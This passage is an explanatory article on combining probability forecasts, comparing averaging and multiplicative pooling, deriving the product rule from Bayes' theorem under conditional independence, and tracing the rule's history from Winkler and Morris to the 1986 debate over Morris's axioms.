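# Combining forecasts by multiplying likelihoods, and what happens when the sources are not independent

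## What does it mean to combine forecasts by multiplying?

Forecast aggregation, which philosophers and statisticians also call opinion pooling, means combining several probability forecasts of the same question into one. For example, a government may want a single probability of an ice-free Arctic summer from a panel of climate scientists who disagree. A source is anything that gives a forecast, such as a person, a statistical model, or a language model. Some formulas average the forecasts and others multiply them, and the results can differ widely.

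Suppose everyone gives an event a 50% chance before seeing any evidence, then two sources look into it and each reports 80%. Averaging the reports gives 80%. Multiplying uses odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Each 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1, so multiplying them gives odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

Either answer can be correct, depending on where the two reports came from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example for each rule. For averaging, the example is a question about "Cambridge" when nobody knows whether it means the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. One report applies to the English city and the other to the one in Massachusetts. If the reports are 30% and 80% and the two readings are equally likely, the right answer is 55%, the plain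 average. If both reports are 80%, the answer is 80%. For multiplying, one model sees an image and another sees the accompanying text, and both start from 50%. When both report 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. Simulations of at least 100,000 rounds matched the formula.

Multiplying forecasts treats them as separate pieces of evidence about one fact, whereas averaging treats them as competing versions of one answer. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) illustrates the case for multiplying with a climate panel on which every expert gives 90% to some event. If each expert started from a much lower probability and reached 90% using information no other member has, the panel's joint probability should exceed 90%, because the experts together have more evidence than any one of them.

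### Outcomes, priors and a single update

An outcome set is a list of possibilities of which exactly one will happen. "Rain" and "no rain" form an outcome set, and so do "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain". The prior is the probability of each outcome before anyone counts the evidence. The likelihood of an outcome is the probability of seeing the evidence if that outcome is the true one. The posterior is the probability of each outcome after the evidence, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

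posterior(k) = prior(k) × likelihood(k) / sum over all outcomes j of prior(j) × likelihood(j)

The division only makes the results add up to one. Suppose that the evidence is a falling barometer, with these invented numbers:

| Outcome | Prior | Likelihood of a falling barometer | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 31% |
| Light rain | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 46% |
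| No rain | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 23% |

The likelihoods add up to 1.3, but they don't need to add up to 1 because they are not probabilities of the outcomes. Only the ratios between them matter (here 8 to 4 to 1), so halving all of them would leave the posterior unchanged.

With two outcomes, the calculation simplifies to multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1. After a positive test, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

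Someone combining forecasts usually has to work backwards, because the sources report their posteriors but not their evidence. If the prior is known, dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio. A report of 80% on an event that began at 50% implies evidence of 4 to 1. The same report on an event that began at 20%, or prior odds of 1 to 4, implies evidence of 16 to 1. The opening example starts from 50% because multiplying by prior odds of 1 to 1 changes nothing.

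Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)). In natural logarithms, 50% has log odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 20% has −1.39, and 94% has 2.77, twice the figure for 80%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, argues that this scale gives a better grasp of how strong a piece of evidence is. Two independent pieces of evidence of equal strength move the log odds twice as far as one does.

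All of this takes the reported 80% at face value, which makes sense only if the source is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the events to which it gives 80% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Real sources are often not calibrated. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared a series of 85 rain forecasts with the actual weather. The forecasts had some relation to how often it rained, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

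### Agreement and independence

Multiplying also requires the sources' evidence to be independent given the true outcome. Two good forecasters can meet this condition and still agree often, because the truth can account for their agreement.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 events happen. Sources A and B each get a hint about every event. Each hint is right 80% of the time, and whether A's hint is right doesn't affect whether B's is. A source reports 80% if its hint points to "yes" and 20% if it points to "no", so both sources are calibrated. On average, they give the same report on 680 events, whereas unrelated sources would match on 500. Someone who hears A report 80% should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that B reports 80% from 50% to 68%.

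Among the 500 events that happen, B reports 80% on 400, or four-fifths of them. A also reports 80% on 400, and B reports 80% on 320 of those, which is again four-fifths. Once the outcome is known, A's report therefore gives no further information about B's. This is called conditional independence, and it holds here even though the two reports are correlated when the outcome is unknown.

Change one thing. A and B no longer have separate hints; both read the same news story, and the story points the right way 80% of the time. Each source alone is exactly as good as before, and still calibrated. But whenever A reports 80%, so does B, and that remains so after the truth is known. The table counts the events on which both report 80%:

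| | Separate hints | Same news story |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 80%, and the event happens | 320 | 400 |
| Both report 80%, and it does not happen | 20 | 100 |
| Share that happens | 94% | 80% |

Multiplying gives the right figure when the two reports rest on separate hints. If they rest on the same story, the second report adds nothing to the first, and 94% is far too confident. Most real pairs of sources fall between these extremes, and a later section works out how much error partial overlap causes.

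Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, trace the distinction to causes. If the truth is the only thing that influences both of two jurors, their opinions are independent given the truth. If sunny weather also makes both jurors more lenient, that independence fails. Even when the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" vote is evidence of sunshine, which makes an "innocent" vote from the other juror more likely. This can happen even if the jurors never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other influences that work the same way, including shared witness reports, a shared methodology, and noise or heat in the room. It adds that the resulting correlation is usually positive, so when one person errs, others are more likely to err too.

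Multiplying likelihoods requires the sources to be independent given the outcome alone. The two readers of the news story are trivially independent if we also condition on their shared cause, the story's contents, but that does not justify multiplying their likelihoods. The person combining the forecasts also typically knows neither the outcome nor what the sources have read.

Multiplying can fail even when the sources' evidence is independent overall, if it is not independent given the outcome. Suppose two people each see a different one of two flipped fair coins and forecast whether the coins match. The flips are independent, and seeing one coin gives neither person a reason to move from 50%. Multiplying their forecasts also gives 50%, which is too cautious, because the two observations together show whether the coins match. The observations are not conditionally independent, because if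 the coins match, one coin determines the other.

### Two ways of averaging

The linear pool is the weighted average of the sources' probabilities. For n sources with weights w₁ to wₙ that are not negative and add up to one, the pooled probability of outcome k is

linear(k) = w₁p₁(k) + … + wₙpₙ(k)

In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Averaging these with equal weights gives 50%. If the third epidemiologist gets a weight of only 1/5 because they don't work directly on polio, and the other two get 2/5 each, the average falls to 46%.

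The geometric pool multiplies too, but it first raises each probability to the power of its weight:

geometric(k) = p₁(k)^w₁ × … × pₙ(k)^wₙ, divided by the sum of the same product over all outcomes

The division is necessary because the geometric means of the epidemiologists' probabilities, about 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 for its failure, add up to less than one. Dividing each by their sum gives 49% and 51%. For a yes/no question, the formula is the same as averaging the sources' log odds and converting the result back into a probability.

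The geometric pool is an average because its weights add up to one, so like the linear pool it returns 80% when every source reports 80%. Dietrich and List find this property compelling when all the sources are interpreting the same information, but not when each has information of its own.

Multiplying the forecasts outright amounts to giving each source a weight of one, so that log odds add where the geometric pool would average them. Strictly, what should add is each source's movement away from the prior. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that this sum is exactly right when the evidence is conditionally independent, and the next section gives the proof. With a prior of 50% nothing needs dividing out, and the rules compare as follows:

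| Reports | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 40%, 80% | 60% | 62% | 73% |
| 30%, 80% | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 20%, 60%, 70% | 50% | 49% | 47% |

The pair of 40% and 80% comes from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025), which compares their average, 60%, with the multiplied forecast, 73%. With a prior of 50%, a report of 40% is mild evidence against the event, so the multiplied forecast in that row is below 80%. Multiplying gives a forecast more extreme than the individual reports only when they are all evidence in the same direction.

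There is a range of compromises between averaging log odds and adding them. Extremizing means multiplying the averaged log odds by a factor above one. With two sources and a prior of 50%, a factor of two is the same as multiplying the forecasts. The best factor depends on the sources' calibration as well as their independence. Tammet and colleagues show that if two sources have independent evidence but each reports log odds twice as large as its evidence justifies, the plain geometric pool is exactly right, because the average of the two doubled figures equals the sum of the correct ones.

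### Scoring the result

Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two reports, the linear pool, the geometric pool and the multiplied forecast all fall on the same side of 50%, so counting right and wrong calls will not show which rule works better. Comparing the rules requires a score that depends on the probability itself.

The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and result, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squares over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the forecaster in his 1950 paper scored 0.19 on ten rain forecasts, while a constant forecast of 30%, the share of occasions on which it rained, would have scored 0.42. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but of little use. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) writes the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score, which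 measures how far forecasts are from how often the event then happens, and a refinement score, which measures how much results vary among occasions with the same forecast.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what happened. The log score and the Brier score are both proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score. They also warn that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

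The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the event in the opening example happens, the multiplied forecast of 94% gets a Brier score of 0.003 and a log score of 0.06, while the average of 80% gets 0.04 and 0.22. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.89 and 2.83 for the 94% forecast, and 0.64 and 1.61 for the 80% forecast. The Brier penalty on a yes/no question can never exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit. It is infinite when an event happens after a forecast of 0%, or fails to happen after a forecast of 100%. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) lists these two cases.

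## When is the product rule exactly right?

Multiplying two forecasts of 80% gave the right answer when the sources had separate hints and everyone started from 50%. The product rule extends this to any number of outcomes and sources and to any prior. It follows from Bayes' theorem and one assumption about how the sources' evidence is related. Statisticians had versions of the rule decades earlier, but *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) derives it especially clearly.

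### From Bayes' theorem to the rule

Suppose there are K possible outcomes with prior probabilities π(1) to π(K), and n sources. Source i has some evidence, Eᵢ, and reports pᵢ(k), the probability of outcome k given the prior and that evidence. The decision maker wants the probability of each outcome given all n pieces of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(k | E₁, …, Eₙ) ∝ π(k) × P(E₁, …, Eₙ | k)

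The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

The last factor is the probability that the sources would hold all this evidence if k were the true outcome. Conditional independence comes in here and nowhere else. If the sources' evidence is independent given the outcome, this factor splits into a product:

P(E₁, …, Eₙ | k) = P(E₁ | k) × … × P(Eₙ | k)

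The answer is therefore the prior times the product of the likelihoods. But the sources report posteriors, so one more step is necessary. Applying Bayes' theorem to source i alone and rearranging gives

P(Eᵢ | k) = pᵢ(k) × P(Eᵢ) / π(k)

P(Eᵢ) is the same for every outcome, so it disappears in the rescaling. What remains is the ratio of the report to the prior. Putting this ratio in for each source gives

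combined(k) ∝ π(k) × [p₁(k)/π(k)] × … × [pₙ(k)/π(k)] = p₁(k) × … × pₙ(k) / π(k)^(n−1)

The power is n−1 because each of the n reports already includes the prior. Their product includes it n times, and the answer should include it once.

The evidence itself no longer appears in the last line, so, as Dietrich points out, a group can use everything its members know without anyone describing it. This helps when the evidence is hard to put into words, such as a juror's impression of a defendant's smile. The rule also doesn't need to give better-informed sources extra weight, because stronger evidence moves a source's forecast further from the prior, which gives it more effect on the product.

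For a yes/no question, taking logarithms gives a simple sum. If L₀ is the prior log odds and L₁ to Lₙ are the reported log odds, the combined log odds are

L* = (1−n)L₀ + L₁ + … + Lₙ

This is the same as L* − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀), so the combined forecast's shift from the prior is the sum of the individual sources' shifts. With more than two outcomes, the equation holds for the logarithm of the ratio of any two outcomes' probabilities. Kahn (2004) remarks in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* that accounts of the rule often neglect the (1−n)L₀ term.

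Failing to divide out the shared prior can lower the combined probability when it should rise. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is right 80% of the time. A positive test raises the probability of disease from 15% to 41%. If two doctors run separate tests with independent errors and both tests are positive, each doctor correctly reports 41%, and the product rule combines their reports into 74%. Multiplying the reports without dividing out the prior gives 33%, which is lower than either doctor's figure.

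### Three outcomes and two sources

The same arithmetic works for longer lists of outcomes. In this invented example, two sources start from a common prior over outcomes A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Source 1 reports | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Source 2 reports | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Product of the reports | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Divided by the prior | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
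| Combined forecast (rescaled) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Uncorrected product (rescaled) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Dividing each report by the prior shows the evidence from each source. Source 1's ratios are 1.2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so its evidence favours A and counts against C. Source 2's ratios are 1, 1.33 and 0.5, so its evidence favours B and counts against C just as strongly as Source 1's. In the combined forecast, A and B both rise above their priors, and C falls from 20% to 5%.

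The uncorrected product gives A 70%, which is higher than either report, although source 2 found nothing that raised A above its prior. The extra confidence comes from counting the prior, which favours A, twice. If the sources have learned nothing and repeat the prior, the product rule correctly returns the prior, but the uncorrected product gives A 66% with two reports and 99% with ten.

### One source at a time

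A decision maker who hears the sources one at a time reaches the same answer. After source 1, the forecast is source 1's report, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying that by source 2's ratios, (1, 1.33, 0.5), gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.05), as in the table before rescaling. Starting with source 2 and then using source 1's ratios also gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.05). The order does not matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order, and rescaling along the way multiplies every figure by the same factor.

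Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, show that Bayesian updating and multiplying forecasts are the same operation, since both multiply probabilities and rescale the result. A flat forecast acts like the number 1 because multiplying by it changes nothing. Any forecast without zeros has an inverse, so a prior without zeros can be divided out by multiplying by its inverse.

When updating in sequence, the decision maker has to divide each source's report by the prior that source started from. Source 2 started from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the decision maker divides its report by those numbers, even though the decision maker's forecast has changed since hearing source 1. If source 2 had instead heard source 1's forecast and updated from there, its report would already reflect both sets of evidence, and the decision maker should adopt it unchanged.

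Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a related problem for people who pool more than once. Suppose two people start from 50%, each finds evidence that favors an event 4 to 1, and they multiply their forecasts to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If they meet again having learned nothing new, each reports 94%, and multiplying again gives 256 to 1, or 99.6%. They can avoid this by treating the 94% as their new common prior and dividing it out once. To do so, they have to remember what they have already shared, and Pettigrew and Weisberg think this may be a significant burden.

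### The four conditions

The derivation assumes that all sources forecast the same set of outcomes, give calibrated reports, and start from a common prior, and that their evidence is independent given each outcome.

The product rule requires all sources to give probabilities for the same set of outcomes. If one source gives separate probabilities for heavy rain and light rain while another gives only a probability of rain, the second source has no probability for heavy rain to multiply. Dietrich also assumes, mainly for technical convenience, that no source reports a probability of exactly zero. If one did, the product for that outcome would be zero whatever the others reported.

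Calibration here means that each report correctly combines the prior with the source's evidence. If both doctors ignore how rare the disease is and report 80%, the accuracy of the test, the product rule divides out a prior that the reports never included and gives 99% instead of 74%. Kong and colleagues also consider doctors who give the prior only part of its proper weight. If each gives it half, in log odds, each reports 63%, and multiplying the two reports without dividing out the prior gives exactly 74%, because the two halves add up to one full prior. A decision maker who doesn't know the prior can therefore do better with sources who half neglect it than with sources who weight it correctly. In their experiment, some participants ignored the base rate, some applied Bayes' rule, and some reported only the base rate, so a decision maker cannot assume one fixed degree of neglect.

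If the sources start from different priors, dividing every report by the same prior misstates their evidence. Suppose that two sources both report 70%, one after starting from 50% and the other after starting from 70%. The second has found nothing, so a decision maker with a prior of 50% should end up at 70%. Assuming that both sources started from 50% gives 84%. Dietrich shows that the rule survives if the sources also report their priors. The decision maker divides each report by that source's own prior, multiplies the ratios together, and then multiplies by a single prior for the group:

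combined(k) ∝ π(k) × [p₁(k)/π₁(k)] × … × [pₙ(k)/πₙ(k)]

This leaves the choice of the group's prior π open. One of Dietrich's suggestions is to average the individual priors. Averaging makes more sense for priors than for final forecasts because all the priors rest on the same shared information, so they differ only in how people interpret it. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs differ only when their information does, which would make everyone's priors match. Dietrich disagrees, and even if Harsanyi is right, people cannot be expected to remember a prior they held before all their experiences.

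Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when the priors differ and nobody knows them, multiplying the final reports is equivalent to multiplying the priors together and updating the result on everyone's evidence. This can be reasonable if the decision maker thinks the other person's prior reflects real insight, such as experience with similar cases.

The independence condition can fail even when two people gather their evidence separately. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) includes an example from Mark Schervish in which two people watch different flips of the same coin and forecast another flip of it. If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand and each person sees 7 heads in 10 flips, each should give the next flip a 67% chance of heads. Someone who saw all 20 flips would say 68%, but the product rule gives 80%. The two sets of flips are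 independent given the coin's bias, but not given the result of the next flip, because both depend on the bias and the next flip gives little information about it. If the two people instead report probabilities for each possible bias, multiplying gives exactly the right forecast. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's version, one person sees 5 heads in 20 flips and the other sees 15 in 20, and multiplying their forecasts gives the same result as seeing 20 heads in 40 flips.

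With three or more sources, independence has to hold for the whole group. It is not enough that each pair of sources is independent.

Conditional independence is sufficient for the product rule to be exactly right, but Dawid and colleagues prove that it is not necessary. The rule stays exact if dependence changes the probability of the sources' evidence by the same factor under every outcome, since only ratios between outcomes matter. Suppose two weather forecasters both get hints that are right 80% of the time on easy days and 60% of the time on hard days, and easy days are no rainier than hard ones. Their reports are dependent even given that it rained, because a report of 80% from one forecaster means the day was easy and the other will say 80% or 20%. But two reports of 80% are still 16 times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones, so the product rule is exact. It would stop being exact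 if, among days of equal difficulty, the forecasters' mistakes tended to fall on the same days.

### The evidence and the report

When the evidence comes from a forecaster, "likelihood" can mean either the probability of the forecaster's evidence given an outcome or the probability that the forecaster would state a particular number given that outcome. The derivation uses the probability of the evidence, but someone who hears only the number needs the probability of the number.

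For a calibrated source, the two lead to the same answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, each source reports 80% on 400 of the 500 events that happen and on 100 of the 500 that don't. That ratio of 4 to 1 is also the strength of its hint. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if the sources share a prior and their evidence is conditionally independent, learning their reports leads to the same forecast as learning their evidence. This can fail without conditional independence. The two people who each saw one of two coins both reported 50% on whether the coins matched, and nobody could tell from those reports whether they did.

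Suppose the source still says 80% or 20%, but its hint is right only 60% of the time. It says 80% on 300 of the events that happen and on 200 of those that don't, so a forecast of 80% is only 3-to-2 evidence that the event will happen. If two such sources have independent hints and both say 80%, the combined forecast should be 69%, but taking their numbers at face value gives 94%.

A decision maker who knows how often a source states each number under each outcome can correct for the source's reporting habits by applying Bayes' rule to the statements themselves. Statisticians call this approach supra-Bayesian. Dietrich doubts it is practical, because it is unclear where these likelihoods would come from. A group trying to agree on them might face a harder pooling problem than the one it started with.

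### Genest and Schervish's formula

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found a way to correct for miscalibration that requires the decision maker to specify much less. Suppose the decision maker gives a yes/no event prior probability p. For each source, they state only μ, the average forecast they expect from it, rather than the full distribution of forecasts it might give. They must also update consistently, which means that for every distribution of forecasts with mean μ, their probability after hearing the forecast must equal p on average.

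As Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, recount, only one kind of formula satisfies this. After hearing a single source report q, the decision maker's probability must be

p*(q) = p + λ(q − μ)

for some constant λ. To see why the formula is a straight line, imagine a source that can report only two numbers, one below μ and one above. The mean then fixes how often the source reports each number, and the consistency requirement places the point (μ, p) on the line joining the two updated probabilities. Since this has to hold for every such pair of numbers, all the updated probabilities lie on a single line. For a calibrated source, μ equals p and λ equals 1, so the formula returns the source's own forecast. A λ of 0 means that the decision maker ignores the source.

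Choosing λ directly is awkward, but Masuda and Irie describe an equivalent method, due to West and Crosse (1992). The decision maker estimates the probability of the event if the source reported 100% and if it reported 0%. These two estimates determine the line. Suppose the prior is 30%, the source's forecasts average 40%, and the two estimates are 60% and 10%. Then λ is 0.5, and a report of 80% gives a forecast of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

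For several sources whose reports are independent given that the event happens and given that it doesn't, the formula becomes a product. Let O₀ be the prior odds and let Oᵢ be the odds that correspond to pᵢ* = p + λᵢ(qᵢ − μᵢ), the corrected forecast for source i. The combined odds are

O* = O₀^(1−n) × O₁ × … × Oₙ

This is the product rule with corrected forecasts in place of the reports. If two independent sources like the one above both report 80%, each corrected forecast is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the product of these odds by the prior odds of 3 to 7 gives combined odds of 7 to 3, or 70%. The product rule applied to the raw reports gives 97%.

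If the decision maker makes no assumption about how the sources depend on one another, the same consistency requirement leads to a sum, p + λ₁(q₁ − μ₁) + … + λₙ(qₙ − μₙ). Masuda and Irie explain that one formula then has to work for every way the reports might be related, and only a sum does. Assuming independence rules out most of those cases and allows a different formula.

The straight line follows from specifying so little about the source, and a particular source may err differently. Kahn uses a different correction, which also requires the average log odds that the source reports under each outcome and how much they vary. Assuming that the reported log odds follow a bell curve under each outcome, Kahn multiplies the source's movement away from the prior, in log odds, by a calibration coefficient, which is below one for an overconfident source. With a prior of 30% and a coefficient of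 0.5, a report of 80% becomes 57%, compared with 50% from the line in the example. For independent sources, Kahn then adds up the corrected movements.

### Why the answer can lie outside the reports

In the three-outcome example, both sources gave outcome C a 10% chance and the combined forecast gave it 5%, which no average of the two could produce. The lower figure makes sense because both sources started from 20% and each found separate evidence that at least halved C's odds against A or B. Someone who held both pieces of evidence would go lower than either source.

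Dietrich calculates what two reports of 75% imply under different common priors:

| Common prior | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 98.8% | 96.4% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

With a prior of 90%, both 75% reports are evidence against the event, so the combined forecast falls below 75%. If the reports stay fixed, raising the prior lowers the combined forecast, because a higher prior implies that the sources found weaker evidence for the event or stronger evidence against it.

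Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use "synergy" for cases where several people's reports push a forecast higher than any of the reports. They argue that synergy is desirable and that rules that never produce it are worse for that reason, though they concede that it may look like a flaw.

Dawid and colleagues give a stronger argument. Suppose a decision maker would adopt either of two experts' forecasts on hearing it alone. Averaging the two forecasts whenever they differ is then inconsistent, unless the decision maker is certain that they will never differ. This is because a forecast that uses both experts' information should vary from case to case at least as much as either expert's own, since more information moves forecasts further from the prior. But an average of two different forecasts varies less than the more variable of the two.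 In the example of 1,000 events with separate hints, each source's forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, compared with 36 for the multiplied forecasts and 25 for the averages.

Pettigrew and Weisberg report a proof by Snow Zhang that extends this result to any rule whose answer always lies strictly between two differing reports, if the number of possibilities is finite. For yes/no questions, the geometric pool is one such rule. The product rule avoids the contradiction because its answers can fall outside the range of the reports.

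These results assume that the decision maker would accept each expert's forecast without correction if it were the only one available. They do not apply to an expert known to exaggerate, whose forecast the decision maker would correct. In the earlier example where the geometric pool is exactly right, both sources exaggerate by reporting doubled log odds.

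## Where did the rule come from?

Decision analysts came to the product rule because they needed to combine several experts' probability distributions for the same unknown quantity into one. An early answer was the linear pool, also known as the opinion pool. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, credits Stone with its first formal justification, in 1961, but calls the result rather weak. Stone's justification also left open how to choose the weights.

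In 1965, Roberts suggested weighting experts by the probability they had given to past results. This proved impractical because the weights of most experts soon approach zero. Someone who gave 60% to what happened on each of 20 occasions ends up with less than a twentieth of the weight of someone who gave 70%, although their forecasts were not very different.

### Experts as samples of data

Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) compared several ways of combining experts' distributions, some mathematical and some using feedback or group discussion. One of the mathematical methods treats an expert's opinion as if it were a sample of data.

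Suppose the unknown is a coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads. An expert who began with no preference among the possible biases has seen 70 heads in 100 flips. Their opinion is now a curve over the possible biases, from a family called the Beta distributions, and a decision maker can recover the 70 and the 100 from the curve alone. If a second expert's curve corresponds to 30 heads in a separate 100 flips, the two together have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, and multiplying their curves gives exactly the curve for that larger sample. Families of curves that keep their form when multiplied this way are called conjugate, and Winkler's method is known as the natural-conjugate approach.

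Other ways of combining the two curves lose information. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, use this example and note that Winkler had plotted a similar one. All three methods in the table put the average estimate of the coin's bias at 50%, but they differ in how much uncertainty remains:

| Method | Combined opinion about the bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Two peaks, near 30% and 70% | 20 points |
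| Geometric pool | As if from 50 heads in 100 flips | 4.9 points |
| Product | As if from 100 heads in 200 flips | 3.5 points |

The combined sample indicates a bias near 50%, but the linear pool gives little probability to biases there. The geometric pool is centered near 50%, as it should be, but discards half of the data.

Winkler also allowed for experts whose information overlaps by raising each expert's curve to the power of a weight before multiplying the curves. In Seaver's account, differences between the weights represent differences in the quality of the experts' opinions, and the sum of the weights represents how independent the experts are. Winkler argued that the sum should lie between one, for complete dependence, and the number of experts, for complete independence. If two experts watched the same 100 flips and saw 70 heads, weights of ½ each correctly return 70 heads in 100,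 while weights of 1 each would correctly add the samples if they had watched different flips.

The weights are less reliable between these extremes. Suppose two experts each saw 60 heads in 100 flips, and 50 of those flips were the same. Together they saw 150 different flips, so weights of ¾ each give the right number of flips, with 90 heads among them. But if 40 of the 50 shared flips were heads, each expert saw only 20 heads in their other 50 flips. The true total is then 80 heads in 150, or 53% rather than 60%. No choice of weights can fix this, because both experts report 60% and the weights only change how concentrated the combined opinion is around that figure.

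Seaver also thought that Winkler's upper limit was unjustified, because experts can provide more information together than their separate opinions suggest. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, but are both wrong only 2% of the time instead of the 4% expected if they were independent. Both are then right 62% of the time, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 31 to 1. Weights of 1 each would give odds of only 16 to 1. To give 31 to 1, the weights must add up to about 2.5, more than the number of sources.

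Seaver tested several discussion-based methods on ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students. Simple averages of the forecasts people made before interacting generally scored as well as forecasts made afterward. Interaction made the forecasts more extreme but less well calibrated.

### The expert's opinion as data

Winkler's weights have a loose interpretation, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to set them. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) started from the decision maker instead. Dietrich credits this paper with introducing the supra-Bayesian approach, in which the decision maker treats the expert's stated opinion as data and updates on it. Morris presented his approach as the first theory of expert use wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability.

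Morris developed the mathematics in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977). A decision maker who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior distribution and rescale. Seaver points out that this treats the decision maker's prior like the opinion of one more expert. For a yes/no event, the same rule would move a decision maker from 30% to 63% after an expert says 80%.

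That is correct if both started from 50% and then found separate evidence. If the decision maker has no evidence and 30% is the prior they share with the expert, the right answer is 80%, since the expert has already taken the prior into account. Dawid and colleagues later set out how to handle both cases. A decision maker who has information that the experts lack can count as an extra expert, but the formula must then use the prior that everyone shared before their information diverged.

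For several experts, Morris's general formula is

combined(θ) = c × C(θ) × p₁(θ) × … × pₙ(θ) × p₀(θ)

Here θ is a possible value of the unknown, p₁ to pₙ are the experts' distributions, p₀ is the decision maker's own prior, and c is the constant that rescales the result. Morris called C(θ) the joint calibration function. It corrects for miscalibrated experts and for dependence between experts' opinions.

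In the earlier example of two sources who both report 80%, C depends on where they got their information. If they used separate hints, the plain product of 16 to 1 is right, and C is the same for both outcomes. If they read the same news story, the answer should be 4 to 1, so C has to be four times as large for "no" as for "yes".

Morris also proved that a panel has a "composite" probability function, which measures the joint information in its members' opinions. The decision maker should treat the composite like the statement of a single calibrated expert. In the formula, it is the experts' product multiplied by C. In the news-story example, the composite of the two 80% reports is a single 80% report.

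C is difficult to find because it can be different for every combination of reports. If experts round their probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points, each has 11 possible reports, and five experts can produce 161,051 combinations. Seaver judged C generally impractical to derive because doing so requires either an inordinate amount of data or very complex judgments.

Dalkey's 1975 model ran into the same problem. It replaces each stated probability with the share of such events that happen, so a 90% forecast counts as 80% if that expert's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The model also needs terms for the dependence between the experts, which Seaver says would often be very hard to determine.

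Seaver showed that both models reduce to multiplying the forecasts and rescaling if the experts are independent and perfectly calibrated and the prior is flat. For two outcomes, this is Bayes' rule with each expert's odds as a likelihood ratio. So by 1978 the product rule was available as a special case of a general theory that almost nobody could apply in full. Seaver considered the simplifying assumptions unrealistic but necessary to make the models usable.

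### Axioms and the 1986 dispute

Another way to avoid specifying C is to list properties that any sensible combination rule should have and work out which formulas have them. Bordley did this in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982), deriving a multiplicative formula for the probability of an event from a set of axioms. Three years later, Genest and Schervish derived the similar formula given in the previous section from Bayes' rule and conditional independence. Their derivation makes it easier to see what a decision maker who uses such a formula may be assuming about the experts.

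Morris (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, also proposed axioms, and used them to explain earlier results and to derive a new method for event probabilities. In 1986, the journal *Management Science* published four papers about Morris's axioms, with an introduction by Winkler and a rejoinder.

Schervish's *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments* made the most damaging claim, that the axioms contradict one another. If so, no rule can satisfy all of them.

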